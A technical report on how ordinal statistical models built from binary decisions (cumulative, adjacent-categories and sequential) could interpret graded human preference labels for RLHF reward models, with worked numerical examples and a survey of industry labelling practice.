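# Ordinal rating models built from binary decisions as a template for graded human feedback on AI outputs

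## How graded feedback is collected and what reward models assume about it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly language models, on human judgements of their outputs. People compare or rate responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to score new responses. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The method matters most where no program can check the answer, such as when judging whether a story is engaging.

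Many of these labels are graded, meaning that the rater chooses one of several ordered categories, such as 4 out of 5 for a single response or "slightly better" for one response over another. A graded label that compares two responses is a graded comparison, and its preference strength is how much better the rater judges one response to be, regardless of which one. Statisticians have analysed graded answers from surveys and examinations for decades, and have three classic models for them: the cumulative, the adjacent-categories and the sequential model. Each builds a grade out of several yes/no decisions. Most reward models are based on a model of a single yes/no decision, so developers have had to improvise when raters give more information than that.

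### From comparisons to rewards

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Raters cannot supply that number directly, since it has no units they could know. They can say which of two responses they prefer. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, writes the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B as a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

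$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because the formula depends only on the gap. A reward of 1.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

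Training uses the same formula to infer rewards from raters' choices. For each labelled pair, the reward model computes the probability of the rater's actual choice, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. With the rewards above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training then adjusts the rewards to lower the total loss over the dataset. Less probable choices have a stronger effect on the gap between the two rewards. The gradient of the loss with respect to that gap has magnitude 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B.

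The formula has no term for strength of preference, so a rater who finds A far better than B contributes the same as one who can barely separate them. Strength could in principle be estimated from how often raters choose each response, since nearly everyone will choose a far better response and the fitted gap will grow accordingly. But that takes many judgements of the same pair, and developers typically collect a handful at most, so the reward model has to infer the size of the gap from similar pairs. A grade provides evidence about the gap from a single rater, provided that raters use the grades reasonably consistently.

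### The formats in use

In the simplest format, raters score one response at a time. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which raters scored each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated research hypotheses from 1 to 9.

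Ratings must be converted into pairwise preferences before a Bradley–Terry model can use them. In the 2026 study, researchers paired up the five hypotheses that each scientist had rated and recorded which of each pair that scientist preferred. This way, a harsh marker's ratings are compared only with each other. The conversion still loses information, though. Wang and colleagues got disappointing results from it in early experiments, and they point out that two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness while one remains preferable. Their raters also compared responses directly, and they consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

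Graded comparisons vary in how many options they offer and in whether a rater can declare a tie. The 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had five options: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, and B much better. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) offered four, with "better" and "slightly better" on each side and no option for a tie.

The preference scale in HelpSteer2 and its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has seven levels, from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better). Raters could choose any level except 0, or mark that neither response was valid. A 0 appears only when the developers average several raters' scores and round the result. Because every individual score is at least one step from zero, a 0 always means that raters disagreed about which response was better, not that any of them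 found the two equal.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's raters first had to choose one of two responses and then say whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (an option that also covered "unsure"). Together, the two answers give an eight-point scale with no midpoint. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta kept four degrees and added a step in which raters could edit the winning response to improve it.

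### What developers do with the grades

Early work on reward models mostly discarded preference strength. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) recorded it as a number from −1 to 1 but trained only on the sign, treating zeros as a 50% label. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers could also express preference strength, but the researchers dropped comparisons at the weakest setting and treated the rest as binary and equal in weight. *AlpacaFarm* trained on its "slightly better" labels, about 18% of the total, as ordinary wins.

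Meta made an early attempt to use the grades in *Llama 2*. The reward model's training loss included a margin, a minimum gap between its scores for the two responses, which was larger for "significantly better" than for the weaker grades. Meta removed the margin for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* after seeing diminishing improvements as the data grew. It trained on pairs labeled "significantly better" or "better" without distinguishing the two, and discarded the more similar pairs. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, object that this wastes labels that took raters extra time to produce.

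There is a case for discarding pairs in which raters only slightly prefer one response. On its own test set, the helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with raters on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs, and 54.7% of "negligibly better" pairs, which is close to chance. People don't always agree with their own earlier judgments either. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs in a second session, they preferred the same response in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better" and in 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better". Random choices would match at least 17 of 29 more than one time in five. The researchers kept only the "much better" pairs for testing models.

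These figures show that a weak grade is poor evidence of which response is better, though it may still be good evidence of how large the difference is. "Slightly better" is evidence that the gap between two responses is small, and a reward model trained without such pairs has to learn what a small gap looks like from examples of large ones.

Since 2025, developers who publish their methods have handled the grades in several incompatible ways. With HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues leave out pairs graded zero and multiply each remaining pair's loss by its preference strength, so "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". For *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple trained its reward model on comparisons and added grades of single responses as regularisation, a secondary term that limits how closely the model fits the main data. Apple also found that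 its human graders disagreed on about 20 to 30% of the preference data, typically where prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure.

Other teams have moved to generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning about two responses before judging them. NVIDIA's reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) predicts the full grade, with a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each response and a comparison grade from 1 to 6. Its training reward depends on how these predictions compare with the human labels. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of reward model, also trained partly on HelpSteer3. The HelpSteer3 labels are for responses from models that were popular in August 2024, so a label format can stay in use years after the models it was chosen for have been replaced.

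In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a team at the e-commerce company Shopee started with a reward model that could only answer "A is better" or "B is better", and added 6,000 examples of ties so that the model could recognise responses of similar quality. When the team then trained its language model against reference answers, it gave a reward of 1 to responses better than or equal to the reference and 0 to worse ones, so the reward did not distinguish ties from wins.

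Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, call the margins and weights ad hoc. They argue that such rules don't explain how a rater arrives at "slightly better", and that somebody must choose the numbers by hand and choose them again whenever the labels change. They make the same criticism of soft labels, which turn each grade into a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest. They propose estimating the boundaries between grades from the data, using a method taken directly from the statistics of ordered categories.

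### Latent trait, threshold and split

Suppose a diner describes curries as mild, medium, hot or very hot. A rating model assumes that these labels reflect a single unobserved quantity, called the latent trait, which here is the heat of the dish. Suppose heat is measured from 0 to 10, and this diner needs a heat of 2 to say at least "medium", 5 to say at least "hot", and 8 to say "very hot". These three numbers are called thresholds. A curry with a heat of 6 has passed the first two, so the diner calls it hot.

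Each threshold belongs to a split, a yes/no division of the ordered categories. "At least hot" against "below hot" is one split, and four categories allow three splits of this "at least" kind. For the curry at 6, the answers are yes to "at least medium", yes to "at least hot" and no to "very hot", so the rating is "hot". Real diners are not perfectly consistent, so statistical models make the thresholds probabilistic. At a heat of 6, a yes to "at least hot" is likely, while at exactly 5, yes and no are equally likely.

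The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. Here "mild" covers two units of heat and "medium" covers three, so treating the words as the numbers 1 to 4 and averaging them assumes an equal spacing that may not exist. Thresholds can also differ between people. A friend who grew up on hotter food might have them at 4, 7 and 9, and would call the same curry medium. People who label AI outputs differ in a similar way, and this difference is called rater severity.

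When a rater grades a single response, the natural latent trait is its quality. For a graded comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues use the gap between the two responses' rewards, as the Bradley–Terry model does, and place thresholds along it. Seven levels need six thresholds. Bradley–Terry is the case with two categories and one threshold, at a gap of zero. Shopee's rule for assigning rewards also has two categories, "at least as good as the reference" and "worse".

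### Two senses of "template"

If a grade can be built from yes/no decisions, a developer could use this in two ways. The first is to change how feedback is elicited, by asking raters to make the decisions one at a time: is A better than B, is it more than slightly better, is it much better? The second is to keep the existing questions and change how the answers are aggregated, using a model built from binary splits to interpret and combine them. Raters don't need to know about this model.

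A model can consist of binary splits even if no rater makes those decisions one by one. When a HelpSteer rater picks "Response 2 is slightly better", a score of +1, an analyst can rewrite that choice as five answers, one for each split between the six options: yes to "at least −2", "at least −1" and "at least 1", and no to "at least 2" and "at least 3". These answers contain the same information as the score, so the rewriting is valid even if the rater chose in a single glance.

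Researchers who collect ratings in steps do not always use a statistical model with the same steps. For *Llama 2*, Meta's raters first chose which of two responses they preferred, then said by how much. The researchers turned the first answer into a binary label and the second into a margin whose size they chose themselves. They did not model the second answer as a decision that followed the first.

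Some researchers design the rating task to suit the model that will be trained on the labels. Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that response, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.10 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Their scheme requires only that labels be right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, and raters can call A "worse", "same" or "better" (scored 0, 0.5 and 1), then 60% "better" and 40% "same" gives the correct average of 0.8. However, raters must now predict how other people would vote instead of judging how much better A is. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) goes further by testing, in a simple grid world, whether teaching people to judge as a given preference model assumes they do makes their answers conform more closely to it.

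The two senses of "template" need separate evidence. If a cumulative model fits a large body of ratings well, that is a reason to use it to combine ratings, but it doesn't show whether people would judge any better if they were taken through the splits on screen. Testing that requires comparable groups of people, one asked with the splits and one without.

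## The three ways to build a grade from yes/no decisions

The simplest model of a single yes/no decision gives "yes" a probability of F(θ − δ), where θ is the latent trait, δ is a threshold, and F is a function that rises from 0 to 1. F is usually the logistic function, which also appears in the Bradley–Terry model. With the logistic function, each additional unit of θ multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7.

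The cumulative, adjacent-categories and sequential models all consist of decisions of this form. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (Tutz, 2020) classifies them by which answers each decision covers. In the cumulative model, every decision covers all the answers. In the other two, each decision covers only the answers that meet some condition, such as having reached the category below.

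In this report, θ is the quality of an AI response and the thresholds belong to the rater. Most of the literature applies these models to examinations and questionnaires, where θ is a person's ability or attitude and the thresholds belong to a question. For example, a response might have θ = 0.5, and a rater who grades from 0 to 3 might have thresholds δ₁ = −1, δ₂ = 0 and δ₃ = 1.5. The differences θ − δ are then 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which the logistic function turns into probabilities of 0.82, 0.62 and 0.27. All three models start from these numbers but produce different distributions of grades.

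### The cumulative model

The best-known cumulative model is the graded response model, which goes back to Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*. Samejima had in mind answers that an examiner can order by how far they get towards a solution, or attitudes that a researcher can order by intensity. The binary model holds for every split at the same time:

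$$P(Y \ge r) = F(\theta - \delta_r), \quad r = 1, \dots, k$$

Here Y is the grade and k is the highest category. An answer is in category r if it is at least r but not at least r + 1, so the probability of a category is a difference between two neighbouring splits:

$$P(Y = r) = F(\theta - \delta_r) - F(\theta - \delta_{r+1})$$

Every answer is at least 0 and none is above k. In the example, category 0 has probability 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, category 1 has 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20, category 2 has 0.62 − 0.27 = 0.35, and category 3 has the remaining 0.27.

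The model can also be derived by assuming that the rater forms a single noisy impression. *A new specification of generalized linear models for categorical data* (Peyhardi, Trottier and Guédon, 2014) credits this derivation to McCullagh (1980). In the diner's case, the perceived heat is the true heat plus a random error, and the label records which two thresholds the perceived heat falls between.

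McCullagh's version is a regression in which explanatory variables determine θ. According to *Cumulative Link Models with the R package ordinal*, the logistic form is widely known as the proportional odds model. It has this name because a one-unit rise in θ multiplies the odds of passing each threshold by the same factor.

### The adjacent-categories model

In an adjacent-categories model, the binary model governs the choice between two neighbouring categories, given that the answer is one of the two:

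$$P(Y = r \mid Y \in \{r-1, r\}) = F(\theta - \delta_r), \quad r = 1, \dots, k$$

When F is logistic, this is the partial credit model, which Masters proposed in 1982 for questions that earn part marks. Andrich's 1978 rating scale model is simpler, because the thresholds are spaced the same way in every question and only the overall difficulty varies.

To get the category probabilities, note that under a logistic F the odds of category r against category r − 1 are e^(θ − δᵣ). Give category 0 a weight of 1. Category 1 then has a weight of e^(θ − δ₁), category 2 has that weight times e^(θ − δ₂), and so on up the scale. Dividing each weight by the total gives

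$$P(Y = r) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{l=1}^{r} (\theta - \delta_l)\right)}{\sum_{s=0}^{k} \exp\left(\sum_{l=1}^{s} (\theta - \delta_l)\right)}$$

where the sum for category 0 is zero. In the example the weights are 1, 4.48, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 15.59. The probabilities are therefore 0.06, 0.29, 0.47 and 0.17.

A threshold in this model is the point at which two neighbouring categories are equally likely. Changing one threshold changes the probability of every category, because it changes the weight of each category above it and therefore the total by which all the weights are divided. The binary decisions are also partly hypothetical, because if a response gets a 3, nobody observes how the choice between 0 and 1 would have gone.

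### The sequential model

Tutz (1990), in *Sequential item response models with an ordered response*, set out the sequential model for items that people solve in steps. Each decision is whether to go on to the next category or stop, given that the answer has got this far:

$$P(Y \ge r \mid Y \ge r-1) = F(\theta - \delta_r), \quad r = 1, \dots, k$$

An answer ends in category r if it passes the first r steps and fails the next, so the probabilities multiply:

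$$P(Y = r) = \left[1 - F(\theta - \delta_{r+1})\right] \prod_{j=1}^{r} F(\theta - \delta_j)$$

The top category has no next step to fail, so the bracket drops out. In the example, the probability is 0.18 that the response fails the first step, 0.82 × 0.38 = 0.31 that it passes the first and fails the second, 0.82 × 0.62 × 0.73 = 0.37 that it passes the first two and fails the third, and 0.14 that it passes all three.

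| Category | Cumulative | Adjacent-categories | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

### Why the same thresholds give different grades

In every model the threshold of 1.5 yields a probability of 0.27, but each model applies that probability to a different set of responses. Suppose raters grade 1,000 responses of this quality. Under the cumulative model, 269 of the 1,000 get a 3. Under the sequential model, 509 get at least a 2, and 137 of those (27%) get a 3. Under the adjacent-categories model, 648 get either a 2 or a 3, and 174 of those (27%) get a 3.

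A thought experiment by Andrich, which Tutz (2019) reconstructs in detail in *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models*, helps explain where the gaps come from. Normally one judge would grade an essay as a fail, a pass or a distinction. Andrich imagines two judges working independently. The first decides whether the essay deserves at least a pass, and the second decides whether it deserves a distinction. Sometimes they contradict each other, when the first says no and the second says yes. If we discard those essays and count the yeses for each remaining essay, the grades follow the adjacent-categories model exactly.

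The four-category example needs three judges, who say yes with probabilities of 0.82, 0.62 and 0.27. All three say no 5.0% of the time. The consistent patterns with one, two and three yeses occur 22.6%, 37.2% and 13.7% of the time. These four probabilities add up to 78.5%, and dividing each by this total gives the adjacent-categories column of the table.

In the sequential model, the same judges work in order and stop at the first no. No answers are discarded, because a no ends the process before a later judge can contradict it. The lowest judge says no 18% of the time, and the response gets a 0 each time. The adjacent-categories procedure gives so few zeros because it keeps only the 5% of cases in which the other two judges also say no. The cumulative model has one judge with one impression. An impression above 1.5 is also above 0 and −1, so contradictions can't arise.

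Raters probably don't do anything like the discarding in their heads. Peyhardi and colleagues hold that adjacent-categories models cannot be directly interpreted in terms of latent variables. Tutz thinks this claim is too strong, because it is easy to invent a process that would fit. For instance, a rater might first pick a pair of neighbouring categories and then choose between them. But the model already fixes how often each pair must come up, so the invented process explains nothing further. Tutz also sees no obvious reason why independent decisions should produce only consistent patterns.

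When raters answer the splits as separate questions, some of their answers may be inconsistent, and the rule for handling these helps determine which model suits the data. If the answers are independent, dropping the inconsistent ones leads to the adjacent-categories model, and ignoring everything after the first no leads to the sequential one. But a single rater's answers are unlikely to be independent, because they are all based on the same reading of the response.

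Changing the thresholds can make one model match another at a single value of θ, but not at all values. Cumulative thresholds of −1, 0.46 and 2.34 reproduce the sequential probabilities in the table. At θ = 2, however, the sequential model gives category 3 a probability of 0.52, while the cumulative model with these thresholds gives it 0.42. *On measurement properties of continuation ratio models* (Hemker, van der Ark and Sijtsma, 2001) cites a 1983 result by Molenaar that with logistic functions none of the three models is a special case of another. Analysts therefore can't directly use a threshold estimated under one model in the others.

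All three models share the basic requirement that better responses should get higher grades. In its weakest form, this means that the probability of "at least r" rises with θ for every r. A stronger form is that, for any two categories, the odds of the higher against the lower rise with θ. Tutz (2019), in *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?*, proves that the logistic versions of all three models satisfy the stronger form. With other choices of F, only the adjacent-categories model is guaranteed to satisfy it.

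### Which models force the thresholds into order

Only the cumulative model requires δ₁ ≤ δ₂ ≤ δ₃, because its category probabilities are differences, which could otherwise be negative. Swapping the upper two thresholds in the example, to make them −1, 1.5, 0, would give the response a 27% chance of being at least a 2 and a 62% chance of being at least a 3, which is impossible. If two thresholds are equal, the category between them has zero probability.

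The other models still produce valid probabilities with the swapped thresholds. The adjacent-categories model gives 0.10, 0.46, 0.17 and 0.28. Category 2 is now less likely than either of its neighbours, and it is not the most likely grade at any value of θ, because it beats category 1 only when θ is above 1.5 and category 3 only when θ is below 0. *Category, Step and Threshold* (Linacre, 2001) describes disordered thresholds as a sign that some category is too narrow ever to be the most probable. Researchers disagree about whether they also show a fault in the categories themselves.

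In the sequential model, the swapped thresholds mean that the second step is hard and the third is easier. The probabilities of the four grades are 0.18, 0.60, 0.08 and 0.14. This is a normal pattern, since many tasks have their hardest part in the middle.

The ordering requirement also limits how the cumulative model can be extended. Suppose greater length makes a response more likely to reach a 3 but no more likely to reach a 2. The two thresholds then move closer together as length grows, and eventually they cross. Peyhardi and colleagues show that if an explanatory variable can take any value, a cumulative model is guaranteed to keep its thresholds in order only when the variable has the same effect at every threshold. Adjacent-categories and sequential models have no such restriction, because their decisions use separate conditional probabilities, each of which can take any value between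 0 and 1.

### Merging categories and reversing the scale

Analysts often merge grades after collecting them, as Meta did with its two strongest grades. The cumulative model still holds after a merge. Merging categories 2 and 3, for example, removes the split between them but doesn't change θ or the other thresholds. If the model is right, a dataset with four grades and a version merged into two should therefore give the same estimates of response quality, apart from sampling error.

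In the adjacent-categories model, merging changes the condition under which the remaining decisions hold. After categories 2 and 3 become one, the neighbour of category 1 is the merged category, and the log odds between them are

$$\log \frac{P(Y \ge 2)}{P(Y = 1)} = \theta - \delta_2 + \log\left(1 + e^{\theta - \delta_3}\right)$$

The last term depends on θ, so no fixed threshold can replace it. In the example, the merged category would need a threshold of −0.31 for a response at θ = 0.5 and −0.97 for one at θ = 2. An analyst who assumes a partial credit model for the four grades can't consistently assume a partial credit model for the merged grades too.

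Tutz lists the sequential model as vulnerable too, for the same reason. Merging the top two categories is harmless, because the process ends one step earlier and the remaining steps are unaffected. But merging lower categories breaks the model's logistic form. If categories 0 and 1 are combined, for example, the chance of getting past them is F(θ − δ₁)F(θ − δ₂), a product of two logistic curves, which isn't itself logistic.

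Reversing the scale means numbering the categories from the other end, for example by recording how bad a response is in place of how good. With a symmetric F, such as the logistic function, the cumulative and adjacent-categories models keep their form. Symmetry means that 1 − F(x) = F(−x), so the probability of a no is

$$1 - F(\theta - \delta_r) = F\big((-\theta) - (-\delta_r)\big)$$

which is the original model with the signs of the trait and the thresholds changed and the thresholds in reverse order. The same argument works for a choice between two neighbouring categories, because those two are still neighbours after the reversal. Peyhardi and colleagues call such models reversible, and use the property to separate them from sequential ones.

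A sequential model changes when the direction of counting is reversed, because each decision is conditional on the ones before it. If the process counts up from 0, the decision whether to give a 3 applies only to responses that have reached category 2, but if it counts down from 3, that decision comes first and applies to all responses. The probability of a 3 in the upward model is a product of three logistic terms. A downward model with a logistic first step can't match it, because the threshold would have to be 2.34 at θ = 0.5 and 1.91 at θ = 2. Using a sequential model for quality grades therefore requires deciding where the process starts, since a rater who begins with "is this unusable?" and works up is following a different model from one who begins with "is this excellent?" and works down.

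### Adding up the scores

The simplest summary of several grades is their total. Of the three models in their logistic form, only the adjacent-categories model makes the total a sufficient statistic for θ, meaning that the total contains all the information about θ that the individual grades contain.

In the partial credit model, a person's total score contains all the information their grades give about θ. The exponent for category r contains θ exactly r times, so it equals rθ minus the sum of the first r thresholds. When someone answers several questions and the answers are independent given θ, the probabilities multiply and the exponents add. The combined exponent therefore contains θ times the total score, and everything else that depends on θ is the same whichever grades the person received.

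Suppose someone answers two questions, both with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1.5. Scores of 1 and 3 have the same total as two 2s. Under the partial credit model, the uneven pair is 0.22 times as likely as the even one. This ratio is e^(δ₂ − δ₃) for every value of θ, so once the total is known, learning which pair occurred doesn't help estimate θ. The ratio does depend on θ under the cumulative model (0.42 at θ = 0.5 and 0.67 at θ = 2) and the sequential model (0.31 and 0.59), so in these two models the individual scores contain information about θ that the total does not.

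Statisticians have disagreed about how much this matters. Sufficiency lets an analyst compare people with equal totals and estimate the thresholds without estimating anybody's θ. Tutz considers sufficiency less important for the common alternative method, which averages over an assumed distribution of the trait. Samejima argued in 1969 that sufficiency was desirable but absent from many models, and that with fast computers one could use the whole pattern of answers instead of adopting a more restrictive model to get sufficiency.

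Hemker and colleagues report that, among the well-known models, only the partial credit model and its special cases guarantee that a higher total indicates a higher trait θ. Their counterexample for the sequential model has two questions, each with five categories and with steps that alternate between easy and hard. Half the population has θ = 0 and half has θ = 1. Of the people with a total of 3, 64% have the higher trait, compared with 54% of those with a total of 4. In all three models, however, a higher θ always makes high totals more likely. Hemker and colleagues also note that in numerical examples the order is usually wrong only for two or three neighbouring totals, so a decision that depends on a cut-off elsewhere on the scale would not be affected.

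### Placing a performance and taking steps

Tutz illustrates the sequential model with the problem (√49 − 9)³. A pupil scores 0 for failing to find the square root, 1 for getting √49 = 7, 2 for also working out 7 − 9 = −2, and 3 for then cubing −2 to get −8. A pupil can't subtract 9 from the root before finding it, so the steps are real events in a fixed order. The subtraction is easier than the root, which the model allows because each threshold gives a step's difficulty only for the pupils who attempt it.

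Masters used a similar problem, √(9.0/0.3 − 5), to introduce the partial credit model in 1982, and described its thresholds as the difficulties of successive steps. Tutz regards this as a misreading of the model. Masters wrote that the difficulty of the third step governs the chances of someone "who has already reached level 2". That is correct for the last step, because everyone who has reached level 2 of 3 ends in one of the top two categories, but it is wrong for earlier steps. In the worked example, 94% of responses get at least a 1 under the adjacent-categories model, but the probability for the threshold between 0 and 1 is 82%. That is the share of 1s among responses that got a 0 or a 1, so it leaves out every response that got a 2 or a 3. Tutz acknowledges that Masters's later work correctly describes the comparison as a local one between two categories.

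The step metaphor has persisted in teaching. Andrich (2015), in *The Problem With the Step Metaphor for Polytomous Models for Ordinal Assessments*, objects to an instructional module by Penfield that uses it to explain both the cumulative and the adjacent-categories models. Andrich accepts the module's mathematics but argues that the metaphor is incompatible with the structure of both models. Tutz discusses one of Andrich's examples, the grading of a piece of acting. The judge places the performance in a category according to some protocol, without considering how the actor reached that level or seeing the performance move from "fair" to "good" during the evening. A cumulative model needs only a position on a scale and some thresholds that divide it, so "at least good" describes where the performance stands and doesn't imply that it was only fair earlier.

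The argument is convincing about what a grade means, but it doesn't settle how a judge arrives at one. A judge could still silently answer a series of questions before naming a category. Item response trees model such a series and allow each question to depend on a different trait.

A cumulative model can still be reasonable when the process has real steps. In *Bayesian Ordinal Analysis of Cereal Growth Stage Data from Oat Trials*, Cao, Megirian and colleagues (2026) analysed the growth stages of about 1,800 young oat plants at two sites in Western Australia. They chose the sequential model because a plant must pass through each stage to reach the next, and they decided in advance not to switch models on the basis of predictive accuracy. They still describe the cumulative model as a coherent alternative, in which a plant has a continuous developmental age that is divided into stages. Their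 main finding, that plants from deeper sowing were further along after four weeks, held under both models.

There is even a case in which the two descriptions are mathematically the same. Peyhardi and colleagues cite a 1985 proof by Läärä and Matthews that the cumulative and sequential models are equivalent when F is a Gumbel distribution, an asymmetric alternative to the logistic. With F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), multiplying the step probabilities gives

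$$\prod_{j=1}^{r} F(\theta - \delta_j) = F\left(\theta - \log \sum_{j=1}^{r} e^{\delta_j}\right)$$

The left side is the chance of passing r steps, and the right side is a single cumulative split. Sequential thresholds of −1, 0 and 1.5 become cumulative thresholds of −1, 0.31 and 1.77, and the two models then agree for every θ. No amount of grade data could therefore show which process produced the grades. Any reason to prefer the sequential model has to come from knowledge of the task or the scoring procedure.

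Most grades of AI responses resemble grades for acting. A response that deserves 4 out of 5 for helpfulness did not have to pass through 3 first, and a rater can judge it directly. The same is true of grades for coherence, verbosity, and overall quality.

Computer code comes closer to the arithmetic problem. Suppose a rater gives a program 0 if it doesn't parse (the computer can't read it as valid code), 1 if it parses but doesn't run, 2 if it runs but fails its tests, 3 if it passes them, and 4 if it is also well designed. A program must parse before it can run and run before it can pass its tests, just as the square root must be found before subtracting. But a well-designed program can fail a test through one small slip, so the scale puts design last only because its author chose to.

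A scoring rule can create steps where the task has none. Hemker and colleagues describe a Dutch test for second-language speakers in which the candidate hears about a situation, such as having to send a fax without knowing how to use the machine, and says what they would ask a colleague. The examiner first judges the content of the reply. If it is wrong, the score is 0 and the marking stops. Otherwise the examiner judges the grammar and then, if that is good enough, the pronunciation. A candidate can pronounce a wrong answer well but gets no credit for it. Akkermans (2000), in *Modelling sequentially scored item responses*, also presents the sequential model as a description of scores produced this way.

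Developers could write similar rules for AI responses, for example by having raters check safety, then accuracy, and only then style. The sequential model would suit the resulting grades, but they would leave out raters' views on the style of an inaccurate response. The sequential model also requires the strong assumption that a single trait governs every step. This is plausible for three arithmetic operations, but less plausible for an AI model that writes accurate answers in poor prose, or for a program whose author knows a language's syntax perfectly but has no sense of design.

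The same assumption causes trouble for the cumulative model when a grade combines several qualities. Walker cites Anderson's 1984 distinction between ordered categories that group a continuous quantity, such as income quartiles, and assessments, in which a judge combines possibly several inputs into one grade. A helpfulness score is an assessment. Two raters who agree about a response's accuracy and clarity can still grade it differently because they weigh the two qualities differently, and moving their thresholds along a single scale will not fully explain the disagreement.

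## What the three models imply when two responses are compared

A graded comparison has a symmetry that a grade of a single response lacks. Which response gets the name A is arbitrary, so "A is much better" has to become "B is much better" when the two change places. Let Δ be the reward of A minus the reward of B, and number the grades from −K (B better by the most) through 0 (a tie) to K (A better by the most). A swap reverses the sign of both the grade Z and Δ, and should leave the probability alone:

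$$P(Z = k \mid \Delta) = P(Z = -k \mid -\Delta)$$

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its definition of a valid comparison model. The cumulative and adjacent-categories models satisfy it when their thresholds are symmetric around zero. The logistic sequential model can't satisfy it with any thresholds.

### The cumulative model: ties as small perceived gaps

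Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1967. In their model the rater perceives Δ plus some random noise, and calls a tie when the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold τ. With σ for the logistic function,

$$P(A \text{ better}) = \sigma(\Delta - \tau), \quad P(B \text{ better}) = \sigma(-\Delta - \tau)$$

and a tie has the remaining probability. With τ = 0.5 and Δ = 1, A wins 62% of the time, B wins 18%, and 20% are ties. Setting τ to zero removes the ties and gives back Bradley–Terry. As *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) points out, this is just the cumulative model with three outcomes.

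More grades need more thresholds. *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (Tutz, 1986) derives a model for strength of preference from random utilities, with ties as a special case. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) gives the cumulative version for any number of grades. With five grades (B much better, B slightly better, tie, A slightly better, A much better) and thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, the probabilities at Δ = 1 are 0.05, 0.14, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.27. If raters can't declare a tie, the middle threshold is zero, as in the four-outcome model in *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024).

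In Agresti's interpretation of Δ, the odds that A is better by at least a given amount are e^(2Δ) times the odds that B is better by at least that amount. In the example, the odds are 0.37 for "A much better" and 0.05 for "B much better", a ratio of e², or 7.4. Any other mirrored pair of thresholds would give the same ratio.

The thresholds also describe how raters use the scale. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that the probabilities at Δ = 0 show how likely people are to choose each grade when the two items are equal.

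### The adjacent-categories model: strength as reliability

Davidson's 1970 model instead gives "A better" a weight of e^(Δ/2), "B better" a weight of e^(−Δ/2), and a tie a constant weight ν. The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) states that two equally good items tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), and that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly when the outcome is not a tie.

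Rao and Kupper's model lacks this last property, which matters to developers who drop ties before training. With ν set to 0.65, both models give 24% ties between equal responses. At Δ = 1, Davidson's model gives probabilities of 57% for A, 22% for a tie and 21% for B, so the log odds for A among the decided cases are still 1. Under Rao and Kupper's model they are 1.23, so a Bradley–Terry reward model trained only on the decided cases would exaggerate the gap between the responses.

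In Davidson's model, a tie counts as half a win for each side, in the sense that an item's wins plus half its ties contain all the information about its strength. Half wins can also be a good approximation in other models. Cattelan analyses data from 303 students in Vienna who chose between six universities for a semester abroad and could answer "no preference". With Stockholm's strength fixed at zero, London's estimated strength is 0.98 when each tie is split in half and 1.00 in a cumulative model with a threshold for ties.

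Agresti extends the adjacent-categories approach to several strengths. With equal steps between grades, the model is

$$P(Z = k) \propto \exp\left(k\Delta + c_{|k|}\right)$$

where the constants c set how often raters use each strength. They are the same for k and −k, so they cancel when we ask which response the rater preferred, given the strength:

$$P(A \text{ preferred} \mid \text{strength } k) = \sigma(2k\Delta)$$

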